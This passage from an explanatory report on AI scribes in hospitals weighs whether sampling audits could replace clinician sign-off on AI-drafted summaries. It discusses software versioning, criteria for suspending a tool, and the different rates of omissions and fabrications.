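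An audit also applies only to the software version the auditors checked. *One note in three* could not obtain a version number for any of the three scribes. The Victorian Department of Health (2026) warns that AI scribe features can arrive in updates to existing products, without the scrutiny of a formal purchase. A hospital that relied on audits would need its supplier to announce every change, and would have to bring back sign-off until the new version passed. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* also recommends deciding in advance what would make a hospital suspend a tool, such as one serious error or an error rate above a set limit.

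The strongest objection to replacing sign-off with audits is that an audit corrects errors only in the summaries it samples. At an error rate of 0.1%, ending sign-off would let through the seven errors a year that a one-minute read would have caught, and one of them could be a missed cancer. Sign-off also lets doctors add what they learned from talking to the patient, which an audit against the chart cannot supply. This matters for discharge summaries, but much less for pre-visit summaries, because the reader often has not met the patient yet.

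Omissions are still far too common for a hospital to end sign-off on this basis. Fabrications are much closer to being rare enough, at least in the best models. A hospital could begin by leaving fabrications to auditors and a second model, so that clinicians can spend the time saved looking for what the draft left out.
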